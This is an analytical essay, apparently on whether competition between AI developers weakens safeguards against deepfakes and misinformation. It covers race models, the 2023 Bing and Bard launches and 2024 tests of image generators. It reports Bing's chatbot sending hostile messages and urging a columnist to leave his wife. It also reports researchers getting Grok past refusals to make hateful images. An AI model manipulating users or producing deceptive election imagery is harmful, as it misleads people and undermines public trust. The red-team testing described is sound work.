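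On misinformation in general, the dispute is now about causes. *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker et al., 2025) argued that misinformation, defined "reasonably" broadly, is not negligible and affects important beliefs and behaviour. In reply, *Misinformation is a symptom* (Altay and Mercier, 2026) agreed that misinformation should not be ignored and accepted that a false story can determine which false thing people believe, for example that vaccines cause autism. But the paper denied that the story therefore causes people to refuse vaccines, since mistrust may cause both the belief and the refusal. *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden et al., 2026) answered that the influence runs in both directions.

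Tay and colleagues' position seems more plausible in general, because mistrust can make a lie attractive, and the lie can then deepen the mistrust. But AI fakes may still matter little, because the broader definitions that make misinformation common probably include a lot of slanted or selective reporting, which people can produce without AI.

Recent elections have given the sceptics some support. Alex Kotran, a writer on AI and education, had predicted a cascade of crises from deepfakes but reconsidered in November 2026. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) quotes a report from Harvard's Ash Center that found no standout stories, by late October, of deepfakes significantly misleading any group of voters in the US midterms. However, successful fakes might have gone unreported.

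Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability. Whether the calm lasts depends on what caused it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the explanation that quality, cost and distribution limit deepfakes. It reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because they want to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is the main reason for the calm, weaker laws or more tolerant audiences could end it even if the technology stayed the same.

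### Accepting one reply without the other

Someone who thinks fakes are dangerous might still want companies to release image generators early and in steps, so that the public gets practice before the fakes get better. It is also possible to agree with Simon and Altay that fakes rarely change votes and still think the race between developers is reckless, because it could lead them to skimp on testing whether a model can help with hacking.

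### Five disputed questions

The disagreements come down to five questions that evidence could help to settle.

1. Does competition weaken safeguards? People who think it does should reconsider if developers have kept safeguards that cost them users after rivals dropped theirs. Defenders of early release should reconsider if internal records show companies cutting tests or filters because a rival was about to launch. A change in a published policy is weaker evidence, since a company might have dropped a rule because it didn't work.

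2. Can people recognise synthetic images and text? Good results from ordinary people, looking at the output of current systems on their own phones, should reassure the alarmed. Guesses no better than a coin toss would not trouble the sceptics much, because they expect people to judge the source. They should worry if people still fail when they can see who posted the item.

3. How much of it do people meet, and how much of that is false? Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated content at nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity checks, but fact-checkers choose what to check. Records of what a representative group of people saw would be better evidence. If false synthetic items were rare in them and mostly reached people who had looked for them, the alarmed should give ground. If the items often reached people who had not, the sceptics should.

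4. Does it change beliefs, votes or trust? *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) shows how many fakes fail to qualify as harmful. It sets aside 17 claims as only narrowly inaccurate, such as a fake image of Maduro's real detention. It sets aside 19 more because acting on them would have had no serious consequences, and 24 because too few people believed them. The sceptics should change their minds if fakes that pass all these tests measurably alter what people do, or if people increasingly reject genuine recordings. The alarmed should change theirs if large studies outside the laboratory keep finding neither effect.

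5. Can labels, provenance records and disclosure laws help? Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any quick technical fix or targeted regulation can solve the problem, because neither reduces the demand for falsehood. A field trial in which labels made people believe fewer fakes, and no fewer genuine items, should make them more hopeful. Supporters of labels should lose confidence if forgers routinely remove them, or if people start to assume that anything without a label is real.

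## Why rivals might cut safeguards: models and an experiment

A developer that fears losing users to a rival has a motive to cut safeguards. It may also have a motive to keep them, because it fears the harm that would follow from cutting them or expects customers to punish it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which motive should outweigh the other under which conditions, but not what any company actually did.

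### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

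A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team values that at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − D. It has two options:

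- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team.
- It can undercut the leader. Its own AI then succeeds with a probability of just under s − D, and that success is worth 1.

The second team benefits from undercutting the leader when s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore can't keep its safety above D/e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe without creating that reason.

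With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With the same lead and e = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If the leader tried 0.8 instead, the second team would get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 by letting it win, but almost 0.6 by cutting its own safety enough to win. The leader would then trim its safety to get back in front, and the cuts would continue until the leader was at 0.5 and the second team at 0.3. At that point the second team gets 0.3 whether it undercuts the leader or lets it win, so it has no reason to cut further. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

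Neither team is reckless, but racing leaves both worse off. If both could commit to total safety, the leader would still win, and its expected value would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.6.

The size of the leader's lead matters as much as the enmity between rivals. In the model, a shrinking lead lowers the leader's safety even if nobody on its team has become less careful. According to Hinton, Google was comfortably ahead in chatbots until Bing threatened its search business.

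### Why knowing more can make the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so a high µ means that skill usually matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Skill matters a lot, bitter rivals (µ = 2, e = 1) | Skill matters little, milder rivals (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
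|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team can't tell whether cutting a given safeguard would win the race, so it has less reason to cut it. A team that knows it is narrowly behind can work out how much caution to give up. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

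AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row, because they publish test scores and can try each other's products. Keeping them uninformed about each other isn't a practical policy, and the model's designers point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

Extra competitors usually add danger too. When every team's capability is public and both µ and e are 1, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. This pattern does not hold when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

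### What people did in an experimental race

The model assumes that teams calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how 338 people played a race online. Each player acted as a company competing against one other and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Players could see each other's previous choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

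Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. They added the 10 per cent version later. The data supported neither prediction, and people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90 per cent.

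The size of the prize may explain why the higher maximum setback risk made no difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize instead of half. That choice carries a setback risk of about 7 per cent when the maximum is 60 per cent, and 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent. Most people would accept either risk to double their winnings.

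After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. But this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction.

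These patterns need to be tested in a new experiment, because searching the data after the main predictions have failed will often turn up something by chance. Imitation is also hard to separate from the lasting effects of earlier rounds. Two players who provoked each other in the second round may both still be choosing Unsafe in the sixth, whatever each did in the fifth. More importantly, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people take more risks than they would have taken alone.

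If the imitation is real, though, even companies that are well ahead might copy a rival's decision to drop a filter. That would add to the earlier model, in which a large lead protects the leader's safeguards.

### When competition raises spending on safety

Competition can also give firms a reason to strengthen safeguards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others.

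An agency that takes business from a rival gains much more than the industry does, so competing agencies spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. In the model, with five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one agency's accident costs raises its own profit about 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's.

However, joint profit is a low standard because it leaves out harm to everyone outside the firms. Competition also reduces what each firm earns, and therefore what it can gain from investing in safety, so under some conditions more competition lowers total spending on safety.

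The company that supplies the language model may spend too little on safety, even by the industry's own standard, because its safety work helps every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Frontier developers are in this position when they sell other businesses access to their models.

Tsoy models everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. This makes the model more relevant to fakes than a model of a single disaster would be. But the firms in it spend more on safety only because accidents cost them money, and a successful fake usually doesn't.

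### When a warning speeds up a rival

Most people would count a public safety warning as a safeguard. Suppose a developer discovers that its voice generator can get past a bank's identity checks. If the developer warns the public, banks can change their checks, but rivals learn that the generator is very good and may hurry to catch up.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analysed this problem for dangerous capabilities in general. A lab can publish proof of a danger, which prompts others to defend themselves. The proof doesn't directly reveal how advanced the lab's research is, but advanced labs find dangers more often, so a rival can guess that the lab is probably advanced. Labs with valuable leads lose most if the rival speeds up, so they withhold proof more often.

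With the invented numbers in Ding's example, a reward for reporting leads 18 per cent of advanced labs that find a danger to publish it, and 28 per cent of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. Even so, the overall probability of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points, because the defences reduce the risk more than the extra haste increases it. With a larger reward, more labs publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and the probability of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

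Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders in the version with the smaller reward. With this channel, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in risk becomes more than six times as large.

Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if nobody rewards the lab for making them. The proof assumes that an accident would harm the lab too, so the lab would accept the disadvantage of warning only if the warning made an accident less likely on balance. Ding notes that this reasoning can fail if a warning protects the lab's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

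### When outsiders bear the harm

In these models, companies suffer when something goes wrong, whereas deceptive fakes mostly harm outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies such externalities as a market failure. A gradual loss of public trust is diffuse, delayed and hard to trace to its source, and the report states that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms have any of these features.

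Competition further weakens the incentive. Bengio and colleagues add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence about how well these work in the long term.

A small change to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model shows how much the teams' safety choices depend on who suffers. If the winner keeps the full value of its success even when its product harms the public, the second team has no reason to hold back, and it will cut its safety to zero if that is enough to win. A leader who is 0.2 ahead can then keep its safety at 0.2 at most without falling behind, because the second team can cut its own to zero but no lower.

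In the original model, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 raised the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.5. In this version, the same reduction has no effect, because even a team that only mildly prefers winning has nothing to weigh against that preference. The leader also has no selfish reason to keep safety even at 0.2. Ending the race would remove one reason to cut safeguards, but a company without rivals would still have no selfish reason to keep them.

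Models that leave out the public can be misleading about regulation. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), reckless developers move faster than careful ones but risk a setback, and developers copy whoever is doing better. In a short race where recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers learn to be careful without regulation if the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent is a "dilemma zone" where they learn to be reckless even though they would be better off if all were careful, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, the model implies that developers should be allowed to take risks.

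Deceptive fakes would fall into that last group, because they pose little risk to the developer. But "social welfare" in this model is the racers' average payoff. Han and colleagues checked that their results hold when the racers share a setback among themselves, but that version also leaves out everyone who isn't racing. If social welfare included the people deceived by fakes, regulation might be worthwhile at a much lower risk to developers, with the exact level depending on how much harm fakes do.

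### Making developers pay for the harm

Reputation and liability can return some of the cost to the developer. In the changed model, let L be the expected loss to a developer whose product does harm, where L = 1 would wipe out the whole value of winning. Only the developer responsible pays. The second team now undercuts the leader if L, multiplied by its own chance of doing harm, is less than e, the amount it gains by winning. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.4, the results are:

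| Expected loss to the developer responsible (L) | Most safety the leader can keep |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

For example, when L is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.4, the second team has to set its own safety below 0.2 to win. Its chance of doing harm would then be more than 80 per cent and its expected penalty more than 0.4, which cancels out its gain. Full liability allows more safety than the 0.5 in the original model, where both teams suffered from any disaster, because a cautious team that loses the race no longer suffers from the winner's mistake and so has less to fear from losing.

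L depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of incurring it. If a fine would equal the whole value of winning but courts impose it in only half of the cases that deserve it, L is 0.5. Successful fakes are hard to trace to a product, so the chance that they lead to a fine or a damaged reputation may be far lower.

People harmed by AI can seek compensation under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether that law suits general-purpose AI. It is hard to connect a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be divided among the developer of the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that offered the application and the person who used it.

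Fines also have to be large compared with the prize. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer caught being reckless loses its earnings for that round. A high chance of being caught keeps most developers careful in a long race, where they depend on current earnings, but losing one round's earnings makes almost no difference in a short race for an enormous prize.

A minimum standard doesn't require blame to be assigned as precisely. If the law required both teams to keep their safety at 0.7 or above, the second team couldn't go lower. The leader could then keep its safety just below 0.9 and still win, however much the teams disliked each other. But the standard would have to bind everyone. A government may hesitate to impose one if it thinks other countries won't, and a forger can use an open-weight model from a developer outside that government's jurisdiction. Tsoy's model assumes perfect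 enforcement. In it, minimum standards never reduce total investment in safety while the companies stay in the market, but a very strict standard could drive the supplier out.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much it matters that limits bind every lab. It models a race between three labs, assuming a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the chance falls to 57 per cent. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6 per cent. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the model includes only the labs' own losses, not the public's.

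Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and asks for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan predicts it won't slow the race, although the audits might reduce risk by increasing work on safety.

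Audits might do more to curb fakes than to slow development, because an auditor can check whether an image generator has working filters and marks its output. But Gan's examples of areas for the accord's controls are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

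## How Bing and Bard were released in 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft and Google announced chatbots for their search engines on consecutive days. Before each chatbot reached the public, employees warned in writing that it could do harm, and reporters later learned what many of the warnings said. Hinton was describing this episode, which is unusually well documented. Whether it shows safeguards getting weaker depends partly on how careful developers had been before.

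### How developers held back before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but did not release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

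During the delay, researchers at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times. In August, OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious. By November, readers had given the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already available. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

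Other developers influenced even this decision. In May, OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing the second version that many others could already build something similar, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so these groups weren't taking its customers. But withholding a model prevents less misuse once others can build it, so a developer can lose its reason for caution even without commercial rivalry.

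Google held back for longer. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena, which scored 79 per cent on a test of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86 per cent for people. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, wrote that Google would not yet offer outsiders a demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), the team behind Meena wanted at least a limited release, but Google's leaders refused. The team improved Meena and renamed it LaMDA. Two of the team's leading researchers quit in late 2021, frustrated that they could not release it to the public.

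Safety may not have been the only reason Google held back. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for adverts than a page of links, and search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, thought the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, according to The Washington Post's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

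Mustafa Suleyman, a former Google executive who later ran AI at Microsoft, denied in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023) that Google had been cautious, and said it was unwilling to undermine its revenue. He later recalled in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that about half the people at Google were sceptics who thought LaMDA would never be safe and also feared for the search business.

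Gebru had left Google in a dispute and Suleyman had founded a rival, so neither is neutral. But if they are even partly right, Google's caution depended on its search business being secure.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL-E 2 to about 200 people in spring 2022. In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 more people each week. OpenAI still asked users not to share realistic pictures of faces, though outside testers had recommended that DALL-E not generate such faces at all. OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, told The Washington Post that removing realistic faces would have kept the company from learning how to offer them safely (*AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, 2022).

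In July, the rival Midjourney opened to the public with fewer restrictions. On 22 August, the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. It lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described an included safety filter that users could adjust. On 28 September, OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E.

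Stable Diffusion may only have led OpenAI to drop the DALL·E waiting list sooner than it would have anyway. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited better filters and did not mention rivals, and the company had been relaxing its rules before August. It had allowed users to share realistic faces since June, and on 20 July OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) promised to invite a million people from the waiting list.

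Stable Diffusion made OpenAI's filters less useful, because forgers whose requests were blocked in DALL-E could now generate the images on a home computer.

### From ChatGPT to Bard in sixteen weeks

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot |
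| 17 February | Microsoft limits the length of Bing conversations |
| Mid-March | Microsoft lays off the rest of its Ethics and Society team |
| 21 March | Google releases Bard to some users |

ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days. Three months earlier, Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". For instance, it changed the subject if a user asked about religion. LeCun's explanation is favorable to Meta, and people may have preferred ChatGPT because it gave better answers. But other companies could easily have concluded, as LeCun did, that safeguards make a chatbot less appealing.

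Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Grant and Metz (2022), in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*, compared this to pulling a fire alarm. Slides that The New York Times saw in January listed more than 20 products for the coming year, including an image generator. Google prioritized accuracy and removing misinformation for a demonstration of search with a chatbot. For other products it set a lower bar, aiming to reduce misinformation and hateful or dangerous output rather than prevent them.

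Google proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its reviews of possible harms and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's Bing event. In a promotional video, Bard's answer to a question about the James Webb Space Telescope credited it with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Tercek recounts in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Alphabet lost $100 billion of its market value in a day. The loss may have given Google a reason to slow down, if investors were punishing carelessness, or to hurry, if they took the mistake as a sign that Google was behind.

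Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the speed of Microsoft's launch had caught Google off guard.

Within days, people testing Bing reported hostile messages and declarations of love from the chatbot, which sometimes used its internal code name, Sydney. In one long conversation, its replies urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five questions each. Defenders of early release could fairly cite this case, because the public found a serious fault and Microsoft soon acted on it. The fault was easy to find, though, because the strange messages appeared on users' screens and users had every reason to talk about them.

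### The warnings inside Microsoft

In April, The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (2023) described what had happened inside the two companies, based on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees. Around May 2022, ethicists and other staff at Microsoft had warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and, in the newspaper's words, wear away the "factual foundation of modern society".

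Hinton said something similar a year later. Microsoft released Bing's chatbot after its own staff had warned of possible serious harm to public knowledge. The ethicists were making a forecast, and the report contains no evidence that it came true.

Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He said the first company to introduce a product would be the long-term winner "just because they got started first", and that its lead could be a matter of weeks. A belief like this would push a company to cut safety precautions, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model.

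Schillace sent the email in March, after Bing's launch, so it can't have influenced that decision. It shows how one executive thought, and it isn't an order to remove a safeguard. Later events also count against his theory. Google was second with its chatbot, yet by December 2025 Hinton thought it was beginning to overtake OpenAI. But companies act on what they believe at the time, so the belief that weeks are decisive could weaken safeguards just as much even if it is false.

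Microsoft also dismantled Ethics and Society, once one of its largest technology ethics teams, which had advised product leaders on responsible design. In October 2022 it moved most members to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team, and after the launch they recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its wrong answers or mistake it for a human. Microsoft laid off these remaining members in mid-March 2023.

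The reorganisation began before ChatGPT came out, so it wasn't a response to ChatGPT's success. Nadella had decided over the summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Moving ethicists into product groups could give them more influence if the groups listened. It is harder to argue that laying off the remaining members five weeks after the Bing launch strengthened safeguards.

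Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, disputed that the company had been reckless. She said six years of work on AI and ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully", and that its commitment to responsible AI "remains steadfast". Ethics experts on the project had complained that nobody would tell them what data OpenAI had used. Crampton replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that key people did have access to the training data. She also said that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results, and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

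Her reply doesn't answer all of the criticism. The number of people who work on ethics doesn't show whether they can delay a launch, and five current and former employees said Microsoft didn't consistently enforce or follow its own guidelines for responsible AI.

### The review of Bard

In March, two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release. According to two people familiar with the process, the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks.

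Gennai told The New York Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She thought continued training, guardrails and disclaimers had made the chatbot safer.

She gave a fuller account to Bloomberg for *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). She said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

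Only a comparison of the two versions of the document could show whether her edits made the risks look smaller. But if, as her defence implies, reviewers may list a product's dangers but not advise against releasing it, the review is a weak safeguard even when it lists many dangers.

Bloomberg, citing 18 current and former workers and internal documents, also reported that Google's standards had changed. Google scored products on several kinds of risk before launch. In December, Gennai told her team that products still had to score 100 per cent in areas such as child safety. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she said 80 or 85 per cent might be enough, where the company might otherwise have wanted 99. Other staff responsible for safety and ethics said they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI products.

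Employees who tested Bard before its release were often scathing. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. In February, an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

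In reply, Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. It told The New York Times that it used those principles and its "internal governance structures" to share advances responsibly. It also said that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. Some employees agreed that the checks were sufficient and thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

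### How much competition explains

People who are unhappy with their employer are probably more willing to talk to reporters, so the two investigations may exaggerate how many employees objected. The investigations are more reliable about events that the companies confirmed or explained, such as Gennai's changes to the evaluation. There is also a recording of Gennai describing how Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, addressed a council of executives who review new technology. She recalled that he told them, "This is the company priority", asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

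Google kept Meena and its successor, LaMDA, from general release for almost three years, then released Bard 111 days after ChatGPT. The technology had improved by then, and Google said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate. But Google also told The Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about AI it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Together with the code red and the lower thresholds, this is good evidence that competitive pressure weakened Google's review.

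The case is less clear for Microsoft. Bing was a distant second in search, so Microsoft was competing in the hope of gaining users rather than out of fear of losing a large business. It may also have wanted chatbots in its products whatever Google did, since Nadella was pushing them into everything from search to office software.

Microsoft and Google both kept safeguards, limiting their first releases and filtering out hate speech and obviously harmful content. A weaker review does not necessarily make a product more dangerous, because the reviewers might have been too cautious. However, the strange conversations with Bing suggest that at least some caution was justified.

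### Wrong answers and forged evidence

In early 2023, Bing and Bard contributed little to the harm to public knowledge that Hinton feared. At launch, both chatbots produced text for the person who typed the question. A wrong answer about a telescope can mislead that person, but anyone can check it against a search result or an encyclopedia. It is not a forged photograph, and it doesn't make genuine recordings easier to deny. Bad advice about landing a plane or scuba diving could be deadly, but that is a different danger from the one Hinton warned about.

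People could also have used the chatbots to write disinformation and then posted it themselves, as Microsoft's ethicists feared. Neither newspaper investigation identified a campaign that did this. Withholding Bing and Bard would have made little difference to a forger, since ChatGPT was already public and people had been able to download GPT-2 since 2019.

Image generators came much closer to what Hinton feared. In September 2022, a Washington Post reporter used DALL-E to make realistic pictures of Black Lives Matter protesters breaking down the gates of the White House, although OpenAI's rules prohibited political images. The pictures of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket were made with Midjourney, which had been open to the public since July 2022 and had no search engine to protect from competitors. The strongest evidence of weakened review therefore concerns different companies from those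 whose products made the best-known fakes. The public record of the race between image generators consists mostly of launch dates and the developers' own explanations.

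## What competition has done to safeguards on synthetic media since 2024

Since 2024, campaign groups and journalists have repeatedly tested what image generators refuse to make. Their tests show roughly when a safeguard changed, but not why. A company that relaxes a rule may fear losing users to a rival with looser rules. It may also be responding to a new government, complaints about needless refusals or the cost of its filters.

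The timing of the changes is weak evidence of their cause. If fear of rivals were the main cause, a company would tend to relax its rules soon after a rival did, and would seldom tighten them alone. If US politics were the main cause, companies would relax their rules at about the same time, even those whose rivals were stricter.

### The 2024 election tests

In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election on four image generators. Half the prompts asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, and half for election fraud or voter intimidation. The tools produced realistic, misleading pictures in 41 per cent of the 160 tests, though the rate varied widely between tools.

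| Image generator | Failures on candidates | Failures on voting | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 0% | 55% | 28% |

All four companies had written rules against misleading content, so a written rule is a poor guide to what a tool will make. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but it had a lower failure rate than Midjourney because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. A failure rate therefore depends on how good a generator is as well as how strict it is, and it can rise as pictures improve even if the filters don't change.

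These results don't suggest that competition pushed developers towards the loosest rule. OpenAI and Microsoft blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, while Midjourney, a direct competitor, fulfilled most of them. Midjourney then announced that same month that it would block all requests for pictures of Biden and Trump until after the election.

Elon Musk's company xAI took the opposite approach in August 2024, when it added an image generator to Grok, its chatbot on Musk's social network X. Brewster and Rubinson (2024), in *Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, tested it for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Grok made pictures for 16 of 20 prompts based on false news stories, Midjourney for nine and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for two. The test was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Grok and DALL-E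 3.

Grok had some filters. In a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, it refused 14 of 20 hateful prompts as first written, according to The Independent's *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. The researchers eventually got pictures for 16 of the 20.

xAI was openly selling the absence of limits. X had advertised Grok in 2023 as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions" most other AI systems rejected. Its rivals' safeguards gave it something to sell. So competition can put a product with weak safeguards on the market even when no existing company weakens its own.

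OpenAI did not follow quickly. It kept its block on public figures through the November election and for more than four months afterwards.

### OpenAI allows pictures of public figures

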